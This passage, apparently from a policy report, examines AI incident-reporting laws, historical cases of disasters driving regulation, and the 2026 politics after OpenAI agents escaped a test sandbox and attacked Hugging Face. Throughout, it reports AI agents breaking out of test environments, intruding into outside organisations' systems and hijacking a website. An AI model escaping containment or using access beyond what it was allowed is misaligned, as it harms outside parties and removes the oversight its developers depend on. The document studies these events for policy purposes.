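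The law's exception for tests covers only evaluations designed to elicit deception aimed at the developer's own controls. ExploitGym was designed to measure hacking skill, so OpenAI could not easily have relied on this exception. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes the exception too broadly when it says that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

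The hardest requirement to satisfy is that the incident demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena thought the attack was too remote from mass injury or a billion-dollar loss to meet it. But the statute lists unsupervised cyberattacks and the evasion of human control as routes to catastrophe, and about 700 agents had just done both. A company could defend either reading in good faith, which is a serious fault in a reporting rule. The company will usually have to investigate to establish whether a model was deceptive or how much the risk has grown, but officials are supposed to learn of the incident before that investigation is over.

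OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed smaller incidents that summer in which models had broken out of their test environments, and none of these triggered California's rules either, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

### The version New York gave up

Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act in the New York legislature, says the version that legislators originally passed would have forced OpenAI to disclose the attack. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) quotes him complaining that lobbying had produced a law that "allows companies to hide events like this". According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), Governor Kathy Hochul had opened negotiations by proposing California's wording almost unchanged, and legislators then won back a few stronger measures.

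The earlier text, preserved in Counsel Stack's *§ 1420. Definitions*, largely supports Bores. It defined a "safety incident" to include a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" and the critical failure of any technical or administrative control. The attack on Hugging Face fits both descriptions, and the developer did not have to show that anyone had been deceived or hurt.

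The remaining condition was that the event provide "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", and critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. OpenAI might have disputed that the event met this condition, so Bores's "would have required" is a little too strong. But any increase in risk was enough, whereas the enacted law requires a material one. It would have been hard to argue that agents breaking out of a test and into another company provided no evidence of increased risk.

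The earlier version would also have taken effect on 19 March 2026, before the events of June. On 27 June OpenAI's responders learned that agents were using an internal service to get into the rest of the network, which was arguably a critical failure of a technical control. The bill gave developers 72 hours to tell the attorney general and the state's emergency services. A report by 30 June would have reached them ten days before an agent found Hugging Face's credentials. However, the staff on call had seen no need to stop the test, so they might not have recognised the incident as reportable.

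Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, made a similar claim to Mission Local, saying he believed that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024.

### What officials have learned so far

Even a legally required report contains very little. It gives the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened and, in California and New York, whether the developer was using the model internally. It need not include a transcript, an account of the safeguards or a root-cause analysis. New York's office may ask for more, because *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429*, as published by Public.Law, lets it write rules on information after an incident.

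The public will see even less, because all three states exempt the reports from their freedom of information laws and promise only an annual summary, which must be anonymized and combine the incidents. California's first summary is due on 1 January 2027, New York's in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029. California's official page for these summaries, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, had none on file in August 2026.

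Nobody outside government knows how many incidents developers have reported to California. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear "if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". If the first summary records no incidents, readers will not be able to tell whether none occurred, none met the reporting threshold, or companies failed to report them.

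At the same hearing, Bauer-Kahan said the post-mortem OpenAI had promised to publish would probably be more helpful to the state than anything it would get under SB 53 (transcript in CalMatters, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2026). She was right about the level of detail, but OpenAI decided what the post-mortem would cover and left its own handling of the early warnings to a separate review.

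### A mandatory scheme that publishes names

Makers of automated vehicles have had a much stricter duty to report since June 2021, when the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, issued a standing order on crashes. The order covers driverless vehicles and cars with driver-assistance systems that can steer and control speed at the same time. Companies must report a crash that meets the order's criteria if the system was in use within 30 seconds of it. They originally had one day to report the most serious crashes, and an amendment in 2025 gave them five. NHTSA publishes the data with the companies' names.

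The first release, in June 2022, covered about ten months. It listed 392 crashes involving driver assistance, 273 of them in Teslas, and 130 involving more fully automated vehicles, 62 of them Waymo's. NHTSA warned against using these numbers to rank companies. Teslas send crash data to the company automatically, while some other manufacturers may hear of a crash only if a customer complains. The data also do not show how far each company's vehicles had driven. A careful company with a large fleet and good records could therefore look worse than a careless one with poor records.

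The reports have other weaknesses. NHTSA does not verify every report before publishing it, and two companies may report the same crash. Tesla has withheld its written descriptions of crashes as confidential business information. In August 2025 NHTSA opened an inquiry into why Tesla had filed some reports months late. Tesla attributed the delays to a fault in its data collection. The order also covers only crashes, so a company does not have to report a robotaxi that runs a red light without hitting anything.

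A legal duty to report does not guarantee an honest report. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi struck her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging. Cruise later paid the agency a $1.5 million penalty and, in a separate criminal case, admitted filing a false report. Video of the crash proved the omission, and Cruise could be penalised for it because the company had a legal duty to report fully, which would not have applied to a voluntary blog post.

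The order has also helped correct a fault before it injured anyone. In May 2024 NHTSA opened an investigation of Waymo after a series of incidents, including several minor collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers. Waymo changed its software and in 2025 formally recalled about 1,200 vehicles. A reporting threshold of death or bodily injury, like the one in the state AI laws, would have excluded those collisions.

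Crashes are easier to define than AI incidents because the damage is visible, whereas an agent exceeding its instructions may go unnoticed. But NHTSA did not require companies to establish why the software had failed before reporting a crash. A comparable AI rule could require a report whenever a model gained access to an outside organisation's systems without permission. That would have covered the attack on Hugging Face and the intrusions that Anthropic found in its own test records, without any argument about whether they involved deception or catastrophic risk.

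### What to cover, and who has to look

Arnold and Llerena would base the duty to report on how much an event is likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of the risks. Reportable events would include unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced ability in fields such as hacking and biology, and failures of safety or security. They think loss of control and deception should be sufficient to trigger a report, but not necessary. Because existing reports are short, the law could require many more of them without adding much work, while keeping the high thresholds for more burdensome disclosures. They also want regulators to be able to revise the list, since a type of event that is surprising now may become routine within a year.

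The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill from July 2026, would make loss of control reportable even when it causes no harm, according to *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office.

A broader definition would still cover only incidents the developer had noticed. California's deadline begins when the developer discovers an incident, so a company that does not search its records has nothing to report. Anthropic did not know about intrusions dating from April until it looked in July. Arnold and Llerena describe the same problem with risk assessments: a company has a reason to do them badly or not at all if they can create a duty to report and the law sets no minimum standard for them.

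In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, although it had lobbied against SB 53 the year before. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, thinks the cost of monitoring could form a "moat" around established companies (quoted in Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). OpenAI itself warned in 2025 that early-stage teams often cannot absorb such costs.

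Kimura's objection would matter most if the duty applied to small companies. Few of them can afford to train a model with 10²⁶ operations, and a legislature could limit the duty to developers above the $500 million revenue threshold that SB 53 already uses. The duty is useful because, without required monitoring, the most careful company will report the most incidents and look the most dangerous.

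California may move in this direction without a new statute. In September, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). In November, his office announced next steps on mandatory standards and oversight (*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

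### Who is safe to report

The aviation scheme protects individual pilots who report their own mistakes and sends their reports to an agency that cannot punish them. The state AI laws require companies to report. Their reporting sections keep the reports out of public files but do not bar officials from using a report against the company that filed it. In Illinois, a copy goes directly to the Attorney General, the state's chief law enforcement officer. California's emergency office may share reports with other state agencies.

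Certain employees have some protection if they report dangers themselves. Illinois defines a "covered employee" as one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who runs an internal software service and finds that agents have turned it into a message board might not qualify. Late amendments to California's SB 53 narrowed the group it protects, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025).

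This gap matters because automated monitoring misses many incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than monitoring software, reported 38.3 per cent of incidents. Members of the public can also send reports to the three states' offices, but under the laws officials must review developers' reports and only "may" review those from the public.

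### Who investigates

A regulator that receives a four-line report needs a way to find out more. Arnold and Llerena want officials to have the power to investigate serious events, and suggest that outside auditors could gather the facts. Barkett and colleagues go further and propose a body modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates aviation crashes.

The August investigation of OpenAI suggests what such a board would need. The board would have to choose its own questions and the period it examines, since OpenAI excluded the events of May and the adequacy of its safeguards from the investigation. It would need the power to demand records and to interview the staff who handled the first alerts. The developer would also have to preserve the models involved and let investigators run them. No developer is likely to grant all of this voluntarily after a serious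 incident.

The US government set up the Cyber Safety Review Board in 2022 to study major cyberattacks. In a severe report in 2024, the board blamed avoidable errors by Microsoft for an intrusion into US officials' email. The board could not compel companies to give evidence, and no statute guaranteed its existence. In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed its members while they were examining Chinese intrusions into American telephone companies. An AI board that depended on the government's goodwill could also lose its members in the middle of an important investigation.

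A board would also have to attract people who understand the models, most of whom work for the companies it would investigate. The NTSB has a similar problem with aircraft. It lets manufacturers and airlines take part in its technical work but bars their lawyers and insurers, and it writes the conclusions itself.

### What publicity costs

OpenAI's disclosure of the attack in July led members of Congress to demand records and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to open an investigation. California legislators also questioned the company about it at a hearing they had already scheduled. A rival that had suffered the same failure and kept quiet would have faced none of this. Arnold and Llerena note that under a voluntary system, companies that offer information will attract more scrutiny than those that cooperate less.

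A candid post-mortem may state that staff saw a warning and carried on. Other developers could learn most from that admission, but the company's lawyers can foresee a plaintiff reading it aloud in court. New York's law creates no new right for private citizens to sue, as Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427* shows, but it does not prevent a company like Hugging Face from suing on other grounds. A lawyer's safest advice is to publish nothing, or only a short account that admits as little as possible. That would help explain why researchers found only about five proper responses from companies in a database of 962 incidents.

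Outside investigators feel this pressure too. Wijk and colleagues admitted that fear of discouraging future invitations affected how they drafted their report on OpenAI. They also changed some of its structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments on drafts. They deserve credit for disclosing this, but readers cannot tell which sentences would have been harsher if METR had not needed to be invited back.

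If the goal is to learn from incidents, all this is an argument for confidentiality. A developer would have less reason to hide a near miss if it could report it without press coverage, and an investigator with a permanent right of access would be under less pressure to soften a report.

### What secrecy costs

Confidential reports put no public pressure on anyone. A government office may receive a report of a serious security failure and do nothing, as happened for years with warnings about the turbulence behind Boeing 757s. Arnold and Llerena worry that useful information will sit in a state agency with little authority to act on it, and they criticise limits on what states may share about companies' internal use of their own models.

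Secrecy can also stop other companies from learning. Kyla Guru, a policy manager at Anthropic, told the California hearing that the company had reviewed its test logs because of the Hugging Face incident. If OpenAI had reported the incident only to the state, in confidence, Anthropic might not have checked its logs, and three organisations might never have found out that a Claude model had broken into their systems. Arnold and Llerena add that some of the best early questions about the attack came from people discussing it online, including employees of OpenAI and its competitors.

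Voluntary disclosure also fails to tell the public what it most needs to know, because each company chooses what to reveal. An OpenAI employee told Booth that the attack looked like a big warning shot from outside, "but internally, related incidents have been happening for a while". The public had heard little about those incidents. In September Reuters linked OpenAI to an incident the company had not disclosed, in which agents hijacked a German website in May. KQED pointed out that other developers' silence does not mean their models have behaved better.

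This reply is strongest for incidents that hurt outsiders. Hugging Face had a right to know who had attacked it, whatever the effect on OpenAI's willingness to share its mistakes. The reply is weaker when an agent tries a forbidden command and fails. Researchers could learn a great deal from a thousand such attempts, but the public gains little from reading about each one.

### Designs meant to serve both

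In 2024, Ren Bin Lee Dixon and Heather Frase, then at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group in Washington, proposed a hybrid scheme that would combine mandatory reports of serious incidents, voluntary reports of other events, and reports from the public. American aviation has long similarly combined compulsory investigation of accidents with a confidential channel for reporting near misses. Sidhu and colleagues say that no widely adopted system of near-miss surveillance exists for AI, so the voluntary part would have to be built from scratch.

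The law can also let investigators publish findings that courts may not use as evidence. No part of an NTSB accident report is admissible in an American lawsuit for damages, although the public can read all of it. Victims can still sue, but they have to prove their case with other evidence. The NTSB cannot release cockpit voice recordings, though it publishes relevant parts of the transcript. AI investigators could similarly publish the passages of agents' transcripts that explain an incident and withhold those that reveal how a company trains its models. Unlike in the August investigation, the investigators would decide which passages to publish.

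Congress has already combined a duty to report with protection for those who comply. A 2022 law requires critical infrastructure companies to report cyberattacks within 72 hours, and bars regulators from punishing a company based on information obtained solely from its report. A regulator that learns the same facts elsewhere can still act on them. AI developers could receive the same protection in return for accepting a much lower threshold for reporting.

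Arnold and Llerena also suggest setting different deadlines for different reports. A company dealing with an emergency would send a simple notice at once and a full report once the emergency was over. Less urgent events could go into anonymous, combined periodic reports. This would save work and avoid penalising a company for each problem it uncovered.

Anonymity will protect AI companies less than it protects pilots. NASA receives thousands of reports each month, so when it removes a name from one, nobody will guess who sent it. Only a handful of companies train the most capable models, so a summary that mentioned agents attacking a site that hosts AI models would identify OpenAI to anyone who had read the news. Officials could make the details vague enough to hide the company, but other developers would then lose information they needed. Legal protection is therefore likely to encourage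 these companies to be candid more than removing their names would. There are more individual engineers than companies, so a confidential channel for them, run by a body that neither employs nor regulates them, could work much like NASA's.

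## When accidents changed the law in other fields

Most of these designs would need new legislation, and people who want it often expect an accident to prompt it. *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007) reports that scholars commonly say new regulatory laws follow crises, tragedies or scandals. But researchers who start with disasters and trace what followed have found that many led to little change.

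### Why attention is not enough

The political scientist John Kingdon introduced the term "focusing event" in 1984 for a crisis or disaster that pushes a problem onto the government's agenda. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) summarises the theory behind it. Kingdon thought problems, policies and politics develop largely separately. Problems compete for officials' attention, specialists work out policies, and elections, interest groups and the national mood determine what is politically possible. A new law becomes likely when all three come together, which happens only during short "windows of opportunity".

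A disaster draws attention to a problem, but it does not supply a workable proposal or a majority to pass it. Public concern tends to fade once people see what the solutions would cost, so legislators who start drafting after the disaster may finish too late. An organised group can have a proposal ready and keep asking for it after reporters have moved on. The Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989, for example, broke a long deadlock in Congress over oil pollution, and the Oil Pollution Act followed in 1990.

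Kingdon's definition was so loose that almost anything that came before a law could count as its focusing event. Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) made the idea easier to test by defining a "potential" focusing event as one that is sudden, relatively rare, and harmful or suggestive of future harm. The harm must be concentrated in one place or community, and the public and policymakers must learn of the event at almost the same time. The near boarding of the Chinese ship does not meet the last condition, because the military knew about it months before the public did. Birkland called these events "potential" because nobody can tell in advance how much attention one will get.

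### What Birkland found

*After Disaster* compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. According to MIT OpenCourseWare lecture slides on the book, Birkland's model related the attention a disaster received to its media coverage, the damage and deaths it caused, how widely it was felt, how many groups mobilised around it, and those groups' attitudes towards existing policy. The model fitted earthquakes better than hurricanes.

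Birkland also looked at what witnesses told Congress. Witnesses discussing a specific earthquake or hurricane talked mainly about relief. When they discussed no particular event, hurricane witnesses still talked mainly about relief, but earthquake witnesses talked mainly about the national programme for reducing earthquake damage. A likely reason is that the engineers and scientists who worked on earthquakes were organised and had a programme to defend between disasters.

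In *Lessons of Disaster* (2006), Birkland asked when attention to an event leads to new policy, using cases from aviation security, homeland security, earthquakes and hurricanes. He concluded that this requires media coverage, an event that matters to a large part of the public, advocacy groups, and policy ideas that already exist.

Even when governments act, they tend to spend money on disaster relief rather than prevention. Birkland reports that between 1988 and mid-1996 the main federal programme for reducing future damage spent less than 2 per cent of the amount that went to general disaster relief. States could get the programme's money only after a disaster. A 2005 study estimated that each dollar spent on reducing damage yielded four dollars in benefits, but politicians gain more from sending prompt relief.

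Prevention programmes are also easy to abolish if nobody is organised to defend them. In 1997 the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) started Project Impact, which helped communities prepare for natural hazards. Supporters credited it with limiting the damage in Seattle from an earthquake in February 2001, though one earthquake was weak evidence. The Bush administration called the project ineffective and ended it that year. Some members of Congress objected strongly, but few local advocates joined them.

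A disaster can also produce a large reform that addresses the wrong problem. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress moved FEMA into the new Department of Homeland Security. Birkland argues in *Disasters, Catastrophes, and Policy Failure in the Homeland Security Era* (2009) that the attacks exposed failures in areas such as intelligence and immigration control, while the emergency response went reasonably well. In his view, the reorganisation and the new emphasis on terrorism weakened the country's preparation for natural disasters, as Hurricane Katrina showed in 2005. He acknowledges that Katrina might have overwhelmed even the stronger FEMA of the 1990s.

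### Sulfanilamide and the drug law of 1938

In 1937 an American company could legally sell a poisonous medicine, because the Food and Drugs Act of 1906 did not require safety tests. The S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee did not test the safety of its new liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug for bacterial infections that patients had taken safely as tablets and powder. Its chief chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a toxic chemical used as antifreeze. The company checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and smell, and began shipping it in September.

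Elixir Sulfanilamide killed 105 people, 34 of them children, according to The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) puts the total at 107 in its *Time Line*. Nearly all of the agency's 239 inspectors and chemists searched for the remaining elixir, and they recovered all but about 6 of the 240 gallons, according to Ballentine's *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (1981). The FDA could seize it only because the word "elixir" falsely implied that it contained alcohol. If the manufacturer, Massengill, had called it a "solution", the FDA would have had no legal basis for acting.

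In 1933, Senator Royal Copeland introduced a bill to replace the 1906 Act. By 1937 legislators had settled most of their disagreements over the bill, but it had stalled. After the deaths, Congress added a requirement that companies show new drugs to be safe before selling them. President Franklin Roosevelt signed the law on 25 June 1938, about eight months after the first reports of deaths.

The deaths probably made Congress pass the law sooner, and they led to stronger rules on drugs, but Congress might well have replaced the 1906 Act without them. In *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938*, a history of the legislation, Cavers writes that there was seldom reason to doubt that some new law would pass. For five years, the bill's supporters had mainly been trying to stop Congress from removing the provisions they thought essential.

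Other dangerous drugs had not had the same effect. The FDA's commissioner, Walter Campbell, pointed out in 1937 that dinitrophenol had killed and blinded people for years, and that cinchophen, a painkiller, had caused fatal liver damage. Thyroid and radium preparations had poisoned people too. The elixir's victims died within a few weeks of one another from a single product, so their deaths came much closer to Birkland's definition than harm that built up slowly.

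### Thalidomide and the amendments of 1962

Thalidomide was a sedative that doctors in many countries gave to pregnant women for morning sickness. More than 10,000 babies worldwide were born with defects attributed to it. In the United States, Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the FDA, refused to approve the drug because its manufacturer had not provided enough evidence that it was safe. Tantibanchachai's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)* reports that the company nevertheless supplied more than 2.5 million tablets to over 1,200 American doctors for clinical trials, and that about 20,000 patients took them. Seventeen American babies were born with deformities linked to the drug.

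For most Americans this was a near miss, because the 1938 safety rule had kept thalidomide out of pharmacies. But thousands of children abroad had suffered the harm that the United States largely escaped, which made it less reassuring than near misses often are.

A bill was already before Congress this time too, although its sponsor had written it for another purpose. Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings since 1959 on drug companies' high prices and misleading advertisements. His bill was losing momentum when he alerted the press to thalidomide in July 1962. He then added safety provisions that the FDA had drafted. The FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development* records that both houses passed the bill unanimously on 2 October and President John F. Kennedy signed it eight days later. By then Congress had removed most of the provisions meant to increase price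 competition, according to *Orphans in the Market*, a history of policy on drugs for rare diseases.

The best-known new rule required companies to prove that a drug worked. This had little to do with thalidomide, which was an effective sedative. Other rules were more closely related to the disaster. The 1938 law had let a company start selling a drug if the FDA didn't object in time, but now the company had to wait for approval. Patients in trials had to give informed consent, and companies had to report serious side effects.

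These rules had drawbacks. Tantibanchachai reports that the FDA approved an average of 46.2 new drugs a year before the amendments and 15.7 a year in the following decade. It is unclear from these figures whether patients lost useful medicines or were spared useless ones. *Path dependency and the rescuing of the biomedical research enterprise*, a 2026 critique, calls the laws of 1938 and 1962 "crisis-driven regulatory panic" that made companies rely too heavily on animal tests. It points out that thalidomide does not cause birth defects in rats and mice, the most widely used laboratory animals. Its criticism of animal testing is stronger than its charge of panic, since Congress had been working on both bills for years.

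### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. Confusing instruments misled the operators, who cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the reactor's core melted. The building around the reactor contained nearly all the radioactive material. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, estimated that the two million people in the area received an average dose of about one millirem, roughly a sixth of the dose from a chest X-ray. Most later studies found no clear increase in cancer due to the accident, although some researchers dispute this.

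The same type of valve had stuck open in September 1977 at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer, and the operators there had also cut back the emergency cooling. That reactor was running at low power and was not seriously damaged. An engineer at the manufacturer urged colleagues to warn other plants, but 18 months later the operators at Three Mile Island still had not received a warning. The warning about the approach to Dulles had also failed to spread.

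A presidential commission under the mathematician John Kemeny criticised the operators' training, the industry and the NRC. Before the end of 1979, the power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and shares lessons from incidents but keeps its evaluations of individual plants confidential. The NRC set up an office to analyse operating experience and imposed new rules on training, control rooms and emergency planning.

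The accident, which was very public, had therefore led to a largely private system for learning from smaller ones. The companies had a strong reason to take part, because another accident at any plant could have turned the public against all of them. The near miss at Davis-Besse had created no such pressure, even though it provided much of the same technical information.

People still dispute whether the response made the public safer. Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven a year per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one by the late 1990s, which suggests companies ran their plants better. But companies also had a financial reason to avoid shutdowns, and would have gained experience with new reactors anyway. Shutdown counts also measure the risk of a meltdown only indirectly.

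The main counterargument is that coal kills far more people per unit of electricity than nuclear power does, mostly through air pollution, and American utilities cancelled dozens of planned reactors after the Three Mile Island accident. The accident was not the only cause, because rising costs and slower growth in demand had already cut new reactor orders from about 40 in 1973 to two in 1978.

The economist Edson Severnini published more direct evidence in 2017. He studied the Tennessee Valley, where closer NRC scrutiny after the accident contributed to the shutdown of two large nuclear plants in 1985. Coal plants replaced almost all the lost electricity, and babies' birth weights fell in the counties where pollution rose most. The reforms probably made reactors safer, but if they also led utilities to burn more coal, the public as a whole may have been worse off.

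### Laboratory safety after COVID-19

COVID-19 had killed more than 2.3 million people by early 2021. DeLeo and colleagues counted mentions of new diseases in the New York Times and the Congressional Record from 1995 to 2020, and found that COVID-19 increased these mentions far more than SARS, Ebola or bird flu did. Congress passed eleven laws in response between March and August 2020. The laws funded testing, health care and economic relief, or relaxed the rules of existing programmes, but none was designed to prevent another pandemic.

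DeLeo and colleagues argue that the pandemic was not a classic focusing event. It spread over months and across the world, and officials knew about it before the public did. Their data end before the pandemic's first year was over, so they could not show whether prevention would follow once the emergency ended.

Laboratory safety is a harder test, because scientists had warned about it before 2020 and several proposals already existed. Some experiments, often called gain-of-function research, make viruses more infectious or deadly in order to study them. *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that even a small chance that such work had caused the COVID-19 pandemic should have been enough to ban the riskiest experiments. It says that this research continued "largely unfettered" around the world as of August 2025, and suggests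 that political division may have made reform harder than before.

The rules changed more than that implies, especially in the United States. In May 2024 the White House issued a stricter policy on federally funded research with dangerous pathogens. A year later President Trump ordered agencies to replace it, stop funding dangerous gain-of-function research in countries such as China, and pause such funding at home until new rules were ready. A note in the supplement acknowledges the American changes. World Health Organization members also adopted a pandemic agreement in May 2025, but it mainly covers preparedness and the sharing of vaccines and information, and does not ban any type of experiment.

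These measures came four or five years after the pandemic began. Presidents can reverse the American ones, which apply mainly to federally funded research. COVID-19 influenced policy, but it changed laboratory safety policy much less than one would expect from its death toll.

Much smaller incidents had brought a quicker response in 2014. US government laboratories mishandled anthrax and found forgotten vials of smallpox, and within months the White House paused new funding for certain gain-of-function experiments. Nobody is known to have fallen ill. Those incidents clearly involved laboratories, whereas scientists still disagree about whether COVID-19 did. If people cannot agree on what caused a disaster, supporters of a reform will struggle to show that the reform would have prevented it.

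### What lists of successful reforms leave out

Many famous safety laws followed a disaster, but a list of those laws is poor evidence of how often disasters lead to laws, because it leaves out the disasters that led to none. Suppose an industry has 200 serious accidents over several decades, and legislators pass ten safety laws, eight of them soon after an accident. In that case, 80 per cent of the laws followed an accident, but only 4 per cent of the accidents led to a law.

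The drugs on Campbell's list are an example of what such collections omit, at least for the years before 1937. DeLeo and colleagues give school shootings as another example. The shootings attract enormous attention but do not often change policy, partly because groups with opposing views all use the attention to promote their own explanations and remedies.

Some matches between accidents and laws will also be coincidences. If serious accidents happen at random, once every two years on average, the chance of at least one in any 12 months is 1 − e^(−0.5), or about 39 per cent. Roughly two laws in five would follow an accident within a year even if accidents had no influence on legislators. The evidence is stronger for the drug laws because Congress changed both bills in response to the disasters.

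A bill can also lead to publicity. Kefauver told reporters about thalidomide because he wanted to revive his bill. Without the bill, Americans might have heard less about the drug, or heard about it later. A study that treated news coverage as a cause of the law would overlook the bill's role in producing that coverage.

A fair comparison would begin with every accident in a field above a fixed level of harm, regardless of what followed. It would also include near misses like Davis-Besse where records exist. Researchers would decide in advance what counted as a response, such as a binding rule intended to prevent a repeat, and how many years to allow for it. Otherwise, they could count relief payments as reform or extend the period until some law passed.

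Researchers would also need to look at similar periods without accidents, to see how often legislators act anyway. To find out whether preparation matters, they would compare accidents that happened when a proposal and an organised group were ready with similar accidents when neither was. The drug cases cannot show this, because both had a bill waiting. Stalled bills exist on most subjects, so finding one after an accident is weak evidence that preparation mattered. A proposal with strong support might have passed without the accident, so researchers would have to record how close it was to passing beforehand.

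Birkland's studies come closer to this standard than lists of famous laws do, because they follow whole categories of disaster over time, including those that changed little. They support the view that prepared ideas and organised groups help, but they do not give the probability that the next accident in another field will lead to a law. They also do not show whether a law that passes will reduce harm. Researchers would have to measure that separately, as Severnini did for the shift from nuclear power to coal.

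## What the AI incidents of 2026 changed in politics and opinion

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July 2026 that its agents had attacked Hugging Face met most of Birkland's conditions for a potential focusing event. It was sudden, it suggested worse harm to come, and most legislators learned of it when the public did. By early December, Congress had passed none of the major bills to regulate the most advanced AI. The summer's incidents did change how AI companies behaved and what politicians discussed, but several of the demands that people linked to them had been made before.

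### The record from June to December

| Date (2026) | Step | Did the people behind it cite an incident? |
|---|---|---|
| 4 June | Anthropic calls for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development | No, it came before the attack |
| 23 July | Two members of the House of Representatives announce the AI Kill Switch Act | Yes |
| 28 July | AI company employees publish the letter "Pacing the Frontier" | No |
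| By 30 July | Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, says the company has paused training | Yes |
| 3 September | Sponsors of state AI laws ask companies to agree on a slower pace | Yes |
| September | Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls for a slowdown | Unclear |
| 14 September | President Trump calls fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" | Unclear |
| By 22 September | Three senators ask for an investigation of military AI failures | Yes, the Chinese ship and the Minab strike |
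| 29 September | AI companies sign a voluntary accord with the White House | Unclear |
| 3 December | The White House gives six companies until 31 December to hire outside auditors | Unclear, but it carries out the accord |
| By 4 December | Members of Congress have put forward the FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI proposals | Unclear |

By the autumn, politicians could have been reacting to the incidents, the employees' letter or the companies' own warnings, so the link between the incidents and the political response is often unclear.

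The clearest links between the incidents and later changes are inside the companies. Altman called the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI agents the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced OpenAI to pause its own training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Jackson and Ford described the pause that OpenAI announced as brief but sensible "whatever its motivation", and criticised Anthropic, which had spoken in favour of pausing, for not responding. In August OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

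In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026), five legislators who sponsored such laws in California, New York and Illinois asked AI companies to negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" that outsiders could verify. Their reason was that AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act. The incidents they cited were mainly failures to contain and control agents, so a reader could accept all their evidence and still prefer stricter containment to a slower pace.

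Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported Amodei's September call, Axios reported in December. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that Trump opposed a slowdown because China might gain an advantage. The Associated Press reported the "hoax" remark in September. Trump's tone later softened. In early November Reuters quoted him as saying "I don't mind guardrails", but on 19 November, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

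The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September is voluntary. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter, "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later. How much the auditors can find will depend on what the companies are required to show them. OpenAI invited outside investigators in August, but its terms stopped them from assessing its safeguards.

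### A letter about speed

The summer's most prominent demand came a week after OpenAI's disclosure and did not mention it. In "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter reproduced in thezvi's blog post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, employees of frontier AI labs asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Their main reason was that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, which could speed up progress until people no longer understood or controlled the results. They wanted the means to slow down later, not an immediate slowdown. By the next day, 1,224 people had signed.

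Some also explained why. A copy of the list that GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) posted as *Pacing the Frontier* contains 70 public comments from 28 July. Only one, by Walker Smith, a data engineer at Meta, mentions the attack, calling it "a clear and undeniable warning sign". Dawn Song, a vice-president at Meta, cited ExploitGym, the test that OpenAI's agents had been taking, as evidence that agents can exploit real software, but did not mention what the agents did during it. Many of the others wrote about the speed of progress or the pressure of competition.

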